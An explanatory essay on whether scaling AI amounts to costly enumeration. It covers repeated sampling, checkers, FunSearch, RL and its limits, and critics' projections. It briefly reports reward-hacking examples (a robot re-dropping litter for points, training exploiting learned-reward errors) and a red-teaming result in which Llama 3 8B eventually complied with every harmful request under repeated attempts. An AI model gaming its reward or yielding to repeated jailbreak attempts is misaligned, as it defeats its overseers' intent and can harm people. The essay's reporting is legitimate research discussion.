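The best-known study of repeated sampling, *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), takes its title from the monkey theorem. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested models on five kinds of problem: school mathematics, competition mathematics, formal proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, programming contests, and real faults in published software. They made 10,000 attempts at each problem, except for the software faults, where they made 250 because each attempt took many steps.

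| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, software faults | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M, competition mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| Pythia, all eight sizes, programming contests | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

With repeated attempts, a weaker model solved more of the software faults than the best system at the time, which solved 43 per cent in one attempt. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 per cent of the faults for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 per cent for $51.

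The Pythia models' failure on programming contests after 10,000 attempts is the most informative result for the idea that long enough random search produces intelligence. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen little code in training. They acknowledge that a model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually write every correct program, but the Pythia models would have needed far more than 10,000 attempts.

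Pythia-160M's 57 per cent in mathematics probably overstates its ability, since many of the answers are short and a model can sometimes guess them. To see how often a larger model guessed, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which Llama-3-8B had reached the correct answer to a school maths problem, and found that over 90 per cent used valid reasoning. They did not check Pythia's solutions in this way.

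### Why the average follows a power law

Brown and colleagues found that coverage, c, rose with the number of attempts roughly as

−log c = a × k^(−b)

where a and b depend on the model and the task. When coverage is high, −log c is almost equal to the share of problems still unsolved, so that share shrinks as a power law.

A power law is odd here, because on any single problem the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. If p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 1 per cent, the chance that all attempts fail is 37 per cent after a hundred attempts and 0.004 per cent after a thousand. Under a power law with b = 0.5, ten times as many attempts would cut failures by only about two thirds.

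Rylan Schaeffer, Joshua Kazdan and colleagues explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* The problems in a test vary widely in p, the model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt. After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the problems with p well above 1/k and almost certainly not solved those with p well below it. The share of problems still unsolved is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/k.

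Suppose that, for small x, the share of problems with p below x is proportional to x^b. Replacing x with 1/k gives

unsolved share ∝ k^(−b)

If p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average share of problems left unsolved after k independent attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts leave a tenth of the problems unsolved, 99 a hundredth and 999 a thousandth. The failure rate on each problem falls exponentially, but the overall rate falls more slowly because the remaining problems are increasingly hard.

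Schaeffer's team proved that, under mild conditions, the power law appears only if the hardest problems are distributed in this way. The team also checked the explanation against Brown's data on 128 mathematics problems, and found that success on each problem followed the exponential curve while the average followed the power law. An exception from separate experiments, in which researchers repeatedly tried to make models comply with harmful requests, also supports the explanation. Llama 3 8B complied with every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no very hard cases, and the failures fell faster than any power law.

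The power law therefore describes the mix of problems in a test. Schaeffer's team suspects that it is common partly because test designers aim for a wide range of difficulty. A straight line on a log-log plot of coverage is no reason to expect that ten times as many attempts will solve the next problem of interest.

Later work has combined this law with those for training. Brown and colleagues had found that models from one family had coverage curves of nearly the same shape, with better models needing fewer attempts by a constant factor. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found a stronger effect on a set of programming problems, where extra attempts reduced failures faster for models trained with more compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds a term for the number of attempts to the Chinchilla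 formula. If a developer plans to sample many answers, the best choice under the new formula is a smaller model trained on more text than under Chinchilla's rule, because each attempt then takes less compute.

### Choosing an answer without a checker

High coverage is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt is correct. On competition mathematics, Llama-3-8B's coverage rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 attempts to 98.4 per cent with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to choose one answer per problem without seeing the correct answers. They took the most common answer, the one a separate model scored highest, or a combination of the two methods. Over the same range of attempts, their best success rate rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

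Voting can fail on a hard problem because the correct answer may be rarer than a wrong one. Suppose the correct answer appears in 5 per cent of attempts and a particular wrong answer appears in 20 per cent. With ten attempts, the correct answer may win by luck, but with 10,000 the wrong one almost always wins. More attempts can therefore make the final choice worse, as Bay and Yearick warn in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026). They advise stopping early when the answers can't be checked.

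*ScaleDiag* (2026) reports the same gap for a different task, finding the right place to click on a screen. With eight attempts instead of one, four models' coverage rose by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points. Choosing the most central of the eight click locations changed accuracy by −1.4 to +0.3 percentage points. When extra attempts found the right place, often only one or two of the eight were correct.

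### What an imperfect checker does

Programmers can run tests on each candidate program, but the results can be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 per cent of their software problems had unreliable tests, which could pass a program on one run and fail it on the next. For 35 of 122 programming contest problems, the tests rejected some solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

Rejecting correct answers usually just means that more attempts are needed. Accepting wrong answers does more damage, especially on hard problems. Suppose a test suite wrongly accepts one in 1,000 incorrect programs, and a model makes 10,000 attempts:

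- On a problem that it solves 10 per cent of the time, about 1,000 correct programs and 9 incorrect ones pass. A program that passes is correct 99 per cent of the time.
- On a problem that it solves once in 10,000 attempts, about one correct program and 10 incorrect ones pass. A program that passes is correct only about 9 per cent of the time.

Ten times as many attempts would produce ten times as many correct answers and ten times as many checker mistakes, so the percentages would stay the same. Repeated sampling therefore works only on problems where correct answers are more common than the checker's mistakes. On other problems, improving the checker helps more than adding any number of attempts.

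Proof checkers such as Lean verify every logical step, so they can reliably identify a correct proof even when successful attempts are extremely rare. They cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so a person still has to read the statement, which is often much shorter than the proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function whose formal statement takes up nine lines.

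### Search that builds on earlier attempts

Brown and colleagues kept the model's attempts completely separate, and suggested that letting a model see earlier attempts could help. Google DeepMind had already built a system that does this, FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023.

FunSearch looks for a program that scores well on a mathematical problem. It repeats four steps:

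1. Pick a few of the better programs found so far.
2. Show them to a language model and ask for an improved version.
3. Run the new program and calculate its score.
4. Save the program if it works, so that later requests can build on it.

FunSearch makes progress by improving its store of programs, while the language model's parameters stay fixed. Dawkins's weasel program similarly improves by copying its best line, but it alters letters at random, whereas FunSearch's language model writes changes that are likely to make sense as code. To avoid getting stuck, FunSearch develops several separate groups of programs and regularly replaces the worst groups with copies from the best.

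FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of points with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, each point has eight coordinates that can be 0, 1 or 2, which makes 6,561 points. The largest known cap set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512 after trying about a million candidate programs. There are about 10^779 ways to choose 512 of the points, so a blind search would have had no realistic chance, even allowing for the many equivalent solutions.

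FunSearch searched for programs that built those collections, rather than searching the collections directly. Each program gave every point a priority, and a fixed procedure added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. The researchers had chosen a form in which good solutions could be short and partly good ones could earn a partial score. Like the word puzzle that turns HEAD into TAIL, this kind of search depends on useful intermediate steps.

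DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses stronger language models than FunSearch and changes whole programs instead of single functions. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. Its developers report that it needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. A better model thus reduced trial and error, as in repeated sampling.

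### Navier–Stokes

In September 2026, OpenAI used far more compute on a single problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether smooth motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents proved in 88 hours that it can. The agents were copies of a model, and they could run code and message each other. They showed that a fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time under a smooth outside force. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

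The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Someone looking for an example of success through sheer quantity would probably choose this one.

OpenAI guided the agents' search on the Navier–Stokes problem throughout. It first gave the agents several famous problems, along with some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on one of the easier problems, the same question for a fluid without friction, and solved it. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. It told separate groups to try to prove or disprove the statement, encouraged them to take different approaches, and later passed on the most useful findings from each group. It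 also switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through.

Human work also influenced the choice of target. OpenAI began work after hearing a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems. It later traced the rumour to Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Scientific American reports that the pair had spent about a year using language models to develop an approach by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but even a rumour that a problem has been solved is useful to anyone deciding where to search.

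### The October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had given the model. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result took 1 million to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes effort used at least 6,500 times as many tokens.

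The model therefore made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems. OpenAI classed 63 per cent of these 372 as fully solved, or about 6 per cent of all the problems attempted. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a search can sometimes find by trying one case after another. Most of the others were proofs about infinitely many cases, which a search cannot produce by trying cases.

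The release also shows how much depends on the checker. About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he suspected people would find more errors.

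### How many proofs are there to try?

One of the October papers proves in 62 pages that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. At about 3,000 characters a page, the proof is about 186,000 characters long. A monkey typing on 27 keys could produce about 10^266,000 different texts of that length.

Many of those texts would be valid proofs, because mathematicians can word the same argument in countless ways, but they are still a tiny minority. If English carries about 0.7 bits per character, the figure Gwern gives for human readers, there are only about 10^39,000 sensible texts of this length. Even if all of them were valid proofs, a blind attempt would succeed about once in 10^227,000 tries.

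The 130 billion tokens used for Navier–Stokes are negligible by comparison. That many tokens, chosen at random from the 50,257 in Kaplan's experiments, would probably contain a given two-token passage but not a given three-token passage. Since k attempts can multiply the chance of success by at most k, even 130 billion separate attempts could make up for only 11 of the 227,000 zeros. Training, human guidance and the agents' use of their own earlier results had to account for the rest.

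The agents used trial and error, but they tried mathematical approaches instead of strings of symbols. A single prompt could lead to many failed ideas before an agent found one that worked. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten results, so outsiders cannot count the failed attempts. Enumeration is sensible if a model can reduce a problem to a few hundred promising approaches, but it is hard to produce a list that short that includes a good approach.

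The chance of success per attempt matters a great deal for the roughly 3,600 problems without a published result. One failed run is not enough to tell a problem the model would solve 1 per cent of the time from one it would solve once in a million runs. At $100 to $1,000 a run, solving the first would cost about $10,000 to $100,000, and solving the second about $100 million to $1 billion.

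## Does longer reinforcement learning discover new abilities?

Repeated sampling doesn't change a model, but reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts it after each batch of attempts so that later attempts resemble the ones that earned a reward. Greg Brockman was talking about RL when he said that a system able to explore "will learn, given enough time", and a well-known theorem comes close to supporting his claim.

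### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins invented in 1989, keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every state s and every action a. The number estimates the total future reward for taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each action, the algorithm updates the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and α is the learning rate.

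Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges on the correct values with probability 1. An agent that then always picks the action with the highest value follows the best possible policy. The theorem has four main conditions:

- The agent keeps trying every action in every state, without end.
- The table has a separate entry for each combination of state and action.
- The next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and rewards are bounded.
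- The learning rates shrink according to the two conditions of Robbins and Monro.

Language models cannot meet the first two conditions. If the state is the text so far, the 50,257-token vocabulary in Kaplan's experiments allows about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ three-token texts. No model could try every continuation of every text, and a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them instead of a separate entry for each.

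Language models also usually learn from what the current model writes, so their training is "on-policy". Singh and colleagues (2000) explain that a convergence proof for on-policy methods must specify exploration in more detail, because what the system learns depends heavily on the actions it takes. A model that is nearly certain of one approach will rarely try another.

Even where the theorem applies, Q-learning converges on the best policy for whatever reward the designer chose. If a cleaning robot earns a point for each piece of litter it picks up, its best policy may be to keep dropping and picking up the same piece. An agent that learns noughts and crosses will eventually play perfectly, but more practice will not teach it anything else.

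### The combination lock

The theorem also sets no useful limit on how long learning takes. For example, suppose a lock opens after 40 correct choices between left and right. Any mistake sends the learner back to the start, and the only reward comes when the lock opens. A Q-learning table for this lock needs only 80 entries, and the learner can meet all the theorem's conditions. But if the entries start at zero, they stay there until the first reward, so the learner has to choose at random. On average, it needs 2⁴⁰ tries, about 1.1 × 10¹². A lock with 100 steps would take about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

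If every correct step earned a reward, the learner could settle the first choice before moving on to the second. Random guessing would then take an average of two tries per step, or 80 in total. The calculation is the same as for Arthur's lock with wheels solved in a fixed order.

Prior knowledge can help just as much. A learner that already has a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly at each step has a 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent, chance of getting all 40 right. It would open the lock in about 68 tries on average, even if it were rewarded only at the end. Pretraining gives language models this kind of head start.

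### How language models learn from checkable rewards

Checkers work for mathematics and programming, but for tasks such as giving helpful advice, developers often train a second model to predict which answers people prefer and use its predictions as the reward. A learned reward is only an approximation, and training can reinforce answers that score well because of its errors (*What Broke & Why*, 2026).

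A common algorithm for checkable rewards is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, often 16, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Gradient descent then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

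If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has about a 15 per cent chance of getting at least one of the 16 right. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, the chance is about 1 in 60,000.

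Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a more general limit for a simplified language model. If the best policy is up to N times as likely to give an answer as the base model, the one before RL, then in the worst case any algorithm that learns by sampling from the model needs at least about N samples. Cleverer exploration can reduce how many answers need checking, but not how many the model must generate. Under stronger assumptions, exploring token by token can avoid this limit, much as rewarding each step makes the lock easier to open.

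In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much RL can achieve from a good starting point. It trained its V3 base model with RL alone, without first showing it worked solutions. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent of problems solved, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the finished R1 model scored 79.8 per cent, above the average human competitor. R1-Zero's RL stage used only 3.75 per cent as much compute as pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

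### Did the base model already have the abilities?

RL could have produced R1-Zero's gain by teaching the model new ways of solving problems, or by making it use old ones more often. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which by comparing models before and after RL. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

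The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, success on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during RL, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

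Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that the base model gave high probabilities to the RL-trained model's solutions to two competition problems, so it could plausibly have written them itself.

Reinforcement learning (RL) can raise a model's average success rate while making it lose abilities. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20 per cent of attempts and problem B in 1 per cent. After RL, it solves A in 90 per cent and B in 0.01 per cent. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 10.5 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts, the base model has a 92 per cent chance of solving B at least once, while the RL-trained model has a chance of less than 3 per cent.

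ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, reached a different conclusion after training for longer. Khatri and colleagues report that the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks, using about 2,000 updates and 16,000 GPU-hours. The trained model found strategies beyond those of its base model and solved some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt.

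Longer training may explain the difference, but Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both gains and losses in coverage after only 200 updates. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems. On BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved, success on one attempt rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent, and coverage with 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 per cent. On the 2024 AIME, the same training raised success on one attempt but reduced coverage. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a programming test. The choice of tasks can therefore matter as much as the length of training.

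### A few different decisions

Cheng and colleagues also collected 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions and used a language model to sort the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. However, 12.7 per cent of the RL-trained model's answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the RL-trained model's answers used a faster search through sorted lists.

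The base model may already have used these methods. If it used a method in 5 per cent of its answers, a sample of 16 answers would have a 44 per cent chance of not including it. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing only how often a model chooses its existing strategies can either widen or narrow its coverage.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that much of the gain from RL came from a small number of token choices. RL had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. The team let the base model write the answers but substituted the RL-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models preferred different ones. These substitutions affected about 4 per cent of tokens and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright" alone recovered 35 per cent.

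The base model wrote the other 96 per cent of the text, so it must already have had most of the skills it needed. But each substituted token also changed everything that followed, and making the substitutions required training the RL model first. Using the base model's own most likely token at the same places recovered much less, and so did inserting words such as "Wait" by a fixed rule. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the RL-trained model. RL had therefore found useful token choices, but it had also made the model's answers less varied than necessary.

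Pachocki's description of OpenAI's early work fits this account. In *An Alien Mind*, he writes that results from mid-2023 made the company confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models, "unlocking" the ability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought.

### Reaching the first success

The best evidence that RL can do more than unlock existing abilities comes from a task much like the combination lock. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build machines that sort robots by coloured patterns. The paper introduces a new programming language for the game and new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter model failed every puzzle in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

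Training with a reward only for complete solutions failed because the model produced none to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The model improved for about 100 updates and then plateaued, with almost no complete solutions. Finally, they took a model already trained with partial credit and rewarded it only for complete solutions. For about 450 updates it solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent.

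Extra training helped only after partial credit had made success possible. Sun and colleagues also tested how well what the models learned transfers, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. RL-trained models handled harder versions and combinations of familiar tasks, but they mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

Learning easier tasks can also help models solve harder ones. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems and tested them on chains of two to five operations. Success on single operations predicted success on the chains well. If the success rate per operation rises from 30 to 70 per cent, the chance of completing a chain of five rises from about 0.24 per cent (0.3⁵) to about 17 per cent (0.7⁵).

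Wang and colleagues consider this a new ability because they define a problem as beyond a model if the model solves it less than about 2.3 per cent of the time. That threshold comes from a statistical rule for a model that has failed 128 times in a row. But a model that solves the problem 0.24 per cent of the time has about a one in four chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, so others could reasonably say the ability was already there.

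Cai and colleagues used a stronger model as a teacher for problems that the learner could not solve. They first had the learner attempt each problem 256 times to find those at the edge of its ability. In each of three rounds, they showed the learner the teacher's solutions to about 20 such problems and then continued with ordinary RL. Across five models, coverage with 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while RL without the teacher reduced it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions contained information that the learner had not discovered, so this is weaker evidence for discovery through exploration. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model could gain new abilities by learning from a stronger model's solutions.

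Much of the dispute depends on what counts as new. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a strict sense RL never creates an answer that the base model could not have written. But if RL raises the chance of success from one in a trillion to one in two, it finds a solution that nobody could in practice have obtained by sampling the base model.

By this practical definition, RL can produce new abilities when the model has some way of reaching a first success, such as partial credit or easier problems. Once it can solve some problems, it may be able to learn from harder ones. When RL trains the model only on problems it can already solve sometimes, the model mostly succeeds more often and may lose rarer methods. These experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. The leading companies do not publish comparable tests of their largest models before and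 after RL, so outsiders cannot tell how much RL contributed to those models' ability to solve open mathematical problems.

### How performance grows with RL compute

Khatri and colleagues ran the first large study of how RL performance scales, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They measured success on 1,000 problems held back from the training set and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

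R is the success rate after an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling on the success rate, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to one of the fitted values, three times C_mid gives 90 per cent of the possible gain and ten times gives 99 per cent, so more compute after that adds almost nothing.

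The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. For their best method on this model, the curve had a ceiling of a 61 per cent success rate. If the fit is right, longer training on the same problems would never get the model to solve the rest reliably.

Changes to the method or model can raise the ceiling. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 per cent. Allowing longer answers also raised it, but slowed training at first. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) notes that the formula separates changes that raise the ceiling from those that only help a model reach it sooner. Khatri and colleagues found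 that some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings.

Early results may not show where the ceiling is. Cheng and colleagues found that this curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute both fitted their first 200 updates almost perfectly. When they continued to 350 updates, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming began to level off.

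Companies have mostly reported results from the part of the curve that is still rising. When OpenAI (2025) released o3, it said it had increased both RL training compute and the compute for reasoning during use by another factor of ten, and still saw clear gains. o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but a much higher capability score. In Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), success on training problems rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL updates, whether the model gets one attempt or 16. Performance on unseen tasks also improves. However, 16 attempts are too few to test Yue's result, because the base models in that study often needed tens or hundreds to catch up.

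On a logarithmic scale marked in factors of ten, a straight line means that each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. Neither company's results show how far the line will continue. Both companies measured how often their models succeed, which doesn't show how much of the gain comes from abilities that the base model lacked.

### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued for RL on the grounds that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. A squirrel trying to get as much food as possible, for example, needs to see, move, remember where it buried nuts, and anticipate what other squirrels will do. On this view, researchers do not have to design each ability separately, because an agent with a single goal in a rich enough environment will need all of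 them.

Game-playing systems are the best evidence that longer reinforcement learning discovers new abilities. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, rewarded only for the result, and discovered strategies that surprised expert players. Self-play also avoids the combination lock problem. A beginner faces an equally weak opponent, so it wins some games from the start, and the opponent gets harder to beat only as the learner improves. The difficulty of an unsolved scientific problem does not adjust to the learner's ability.

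In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that systems trained mainly on human text will be limited by human knowledge. They want agents to learn over long periods from the effects of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements such as exam results or a user's heart rate. Their main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning with a proof checker.

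One objection is that a reward must exist for the ability that people want. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single number cannot properly represent several conflicting goals, and that maximising such a number could be dangerous. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues, including Singh and Precup, proved that no reward of the usual kind can express certain tasks. Suppose an agent keeps moving between two rooms and should either always turn left or always turn right. If both policies earn the most reward possible, turning left and turning right must be equally good in each room, so turning left in one room and right in the other would earn just as much.

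In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training language models with a checker improved their mathematics and programming but left the quality of their open-ended answers low. A model trained on 46 times as many web questions with a checker did no better on open-ended tests. A learned reward helped, but only when the training questions were also open-ended. Pachocki similarly writes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. In *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, an interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, he discusses extending RL to longer tasks that are harder to check.

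A suitable reward does not guarantee that an agent can learn to maximise it. In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they note that learning can fail in some environments. They conjecture, however, that powerful agents in complex environments will become intelligent in practice. The success of RL in language models only partly supports that conjecture, because those models had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before RL began.

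## Do the critics show that scaling is costly enumeration?

Some critics think today's AI systems are already close to random search, and that scaling them up only lets them make more attempts. Others expect scaling to fail for reasons that have little to do with enumeration. Zhan and colleagues, who compare current systems to brute-force search on most complex tasks, are the only critics discussed here who tried to measure how close the resemblance is.

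### Counting failures before success

Their test, the Survival Game, is modelled on natural selection. A system keeps answering a question until it gets it right, and X is the number of failures before that. X varies from question to question, and a lower average and variance mean more intelligence. Zhan and colleagues treat the cost of blind enumeration as infinite, because nobody could ever pay it. This gives them three levels:

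| Level | Average failures | Variance | How fast the chance of x failures shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | infinite | infinite | more slowly than 1/x² |
| Capable | finite | infinite | between 1/x² and 1/x³ |
| Autonomous | finite | finite | faster than 1/x³ |

The thresholds come from the sums that determine the average and the variance. If the chance of x failures is proportional to x^(−α), the average number of failures is a sum of terms proportional to x × x^(−α), which is finite only if α is above 2. The variance depends on the sum of x² × x^(−α), which is finite only if α is above 3. A system at the Limited level may answer most questions quickly, but the few questions on which it fails an enormous number of times dominate its average.

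The researchers took each system's ranking of the possible answers and counted the wrong answers ranked above the right one, rather than making the system try repeatedly. For a language model, the right answer was the next word in a human-written text. On handwritten digits, a simple linear classifier was Limited, while a network designed for images came close to Autonomous. Nearly all the systems for recognising photographs, searching the web, recommending products and writing text were Limited. The largest language models approached the Capable level in coding.

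Counting failures is useful because accuracy doesn't show how many more tries a system needs when it gets an answer wrong. If two systems are both right 90 per cent of the time, but one finds the remaining answers on its second try and the other on its thousandth, only the latter resembles an enumerator.

But the Limited level also includes systems far better than enumeration. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so its average number of failures cannot be infinite. The vocabulary in Kaplan's experiments had 50,257 tokens, and the best exponent that Zhan and colleagues found for matching photographs to descriptions was about 1.7. If the number of tries followed a power law with that exponent throughout, a model with that vocabulary would need about 40 tries on average to find the right token. Guessing in random order would take about 25,000.

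The test also counts reasonable answers as failures. After "Her name was", a perfect predictor would rank names by how common they are, and would still fail hundreds of times when the writer had chosen a rare one. No model can remove this part of the count, just as no model can get its loss below the entropy of text. Zhan and colleagues assume that the number of failures before one particular answer is proportional to the number before any correct answer. They acknowledge they have not verified this.

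The models did worse on school arithmetic than on competition mathematics, and the researchers concluded that current models "can hardly perform basic addition and subtraction". But on the school problems, a model had to give the final number straight away, while on the competition problems it predicted each word of a worked solution, with all the earlier words supplied. The lower school scores probably reflect having to answer without working through the steps more than they reflect poor arithmetic.

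### The projection of 10²⁶ parameters

Zhan and colleagues then estimated how large a language model must be to reach the Autonomous level. They measured α for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which have 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using only failure counts from 10 to 100. On log-log axes, α rose with model size in roughly a straight line, so they extended the line until α reached 3. Mathematics, law and coding would take about 10¹⁸ parameters, and specialist writing and factual questions about 10²¹. General web text would take about 10²⁶, or 100,000 times the number of neurons in all human brains. If chips doubled in performance every 18 months, developers could train the model for general web text in about 70 years and the model for mathematics and coding in about 30 years.

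The measurements cover a 144-fold range of sizes, and the projection for web text extends them by a further factor of about 10¹⁵. Over that range, a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the projected size. For example, if α grows as N^0.020, where N is the number of parameters, doubling α takes a model about 10¹⁵ times larger, compared with 10¹² times larger if α grows as N^0.025.

The researchers call their straight-line projection optimistic because the largest models fell below the line on several tasks. They also found that newer models tended to do better than older ones, so the line moves as methods improve. The projection doesn't account for models that reason at length before answering.

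Zhan and colleagues wrote that it would be almost infeasible for a system below the Autonomous level to reach solutions by itself. For mathematics, that was wrong within two years. In 2026 OpenAI's models solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, typically for $100 to $1,000 each. Those models were much smaller than one with 10¹⁸ parameters, which nobody has built. By the paper's figures, just loading a model that size would take about 50 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, costing $1.5 trillion.

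The 2026 models may still be below the paper's Autonomous level. OpenAI published no result for about nine tenths of the problems it tried, and *Humanity's First Exam* found that leading models still fail unpredictably on easy questions. The mistake was to infer from a system's worst failures that it could achieve little without supervision. When a checker can detect a success, a developer can abandon the hopeless cases and keep the easy successes.

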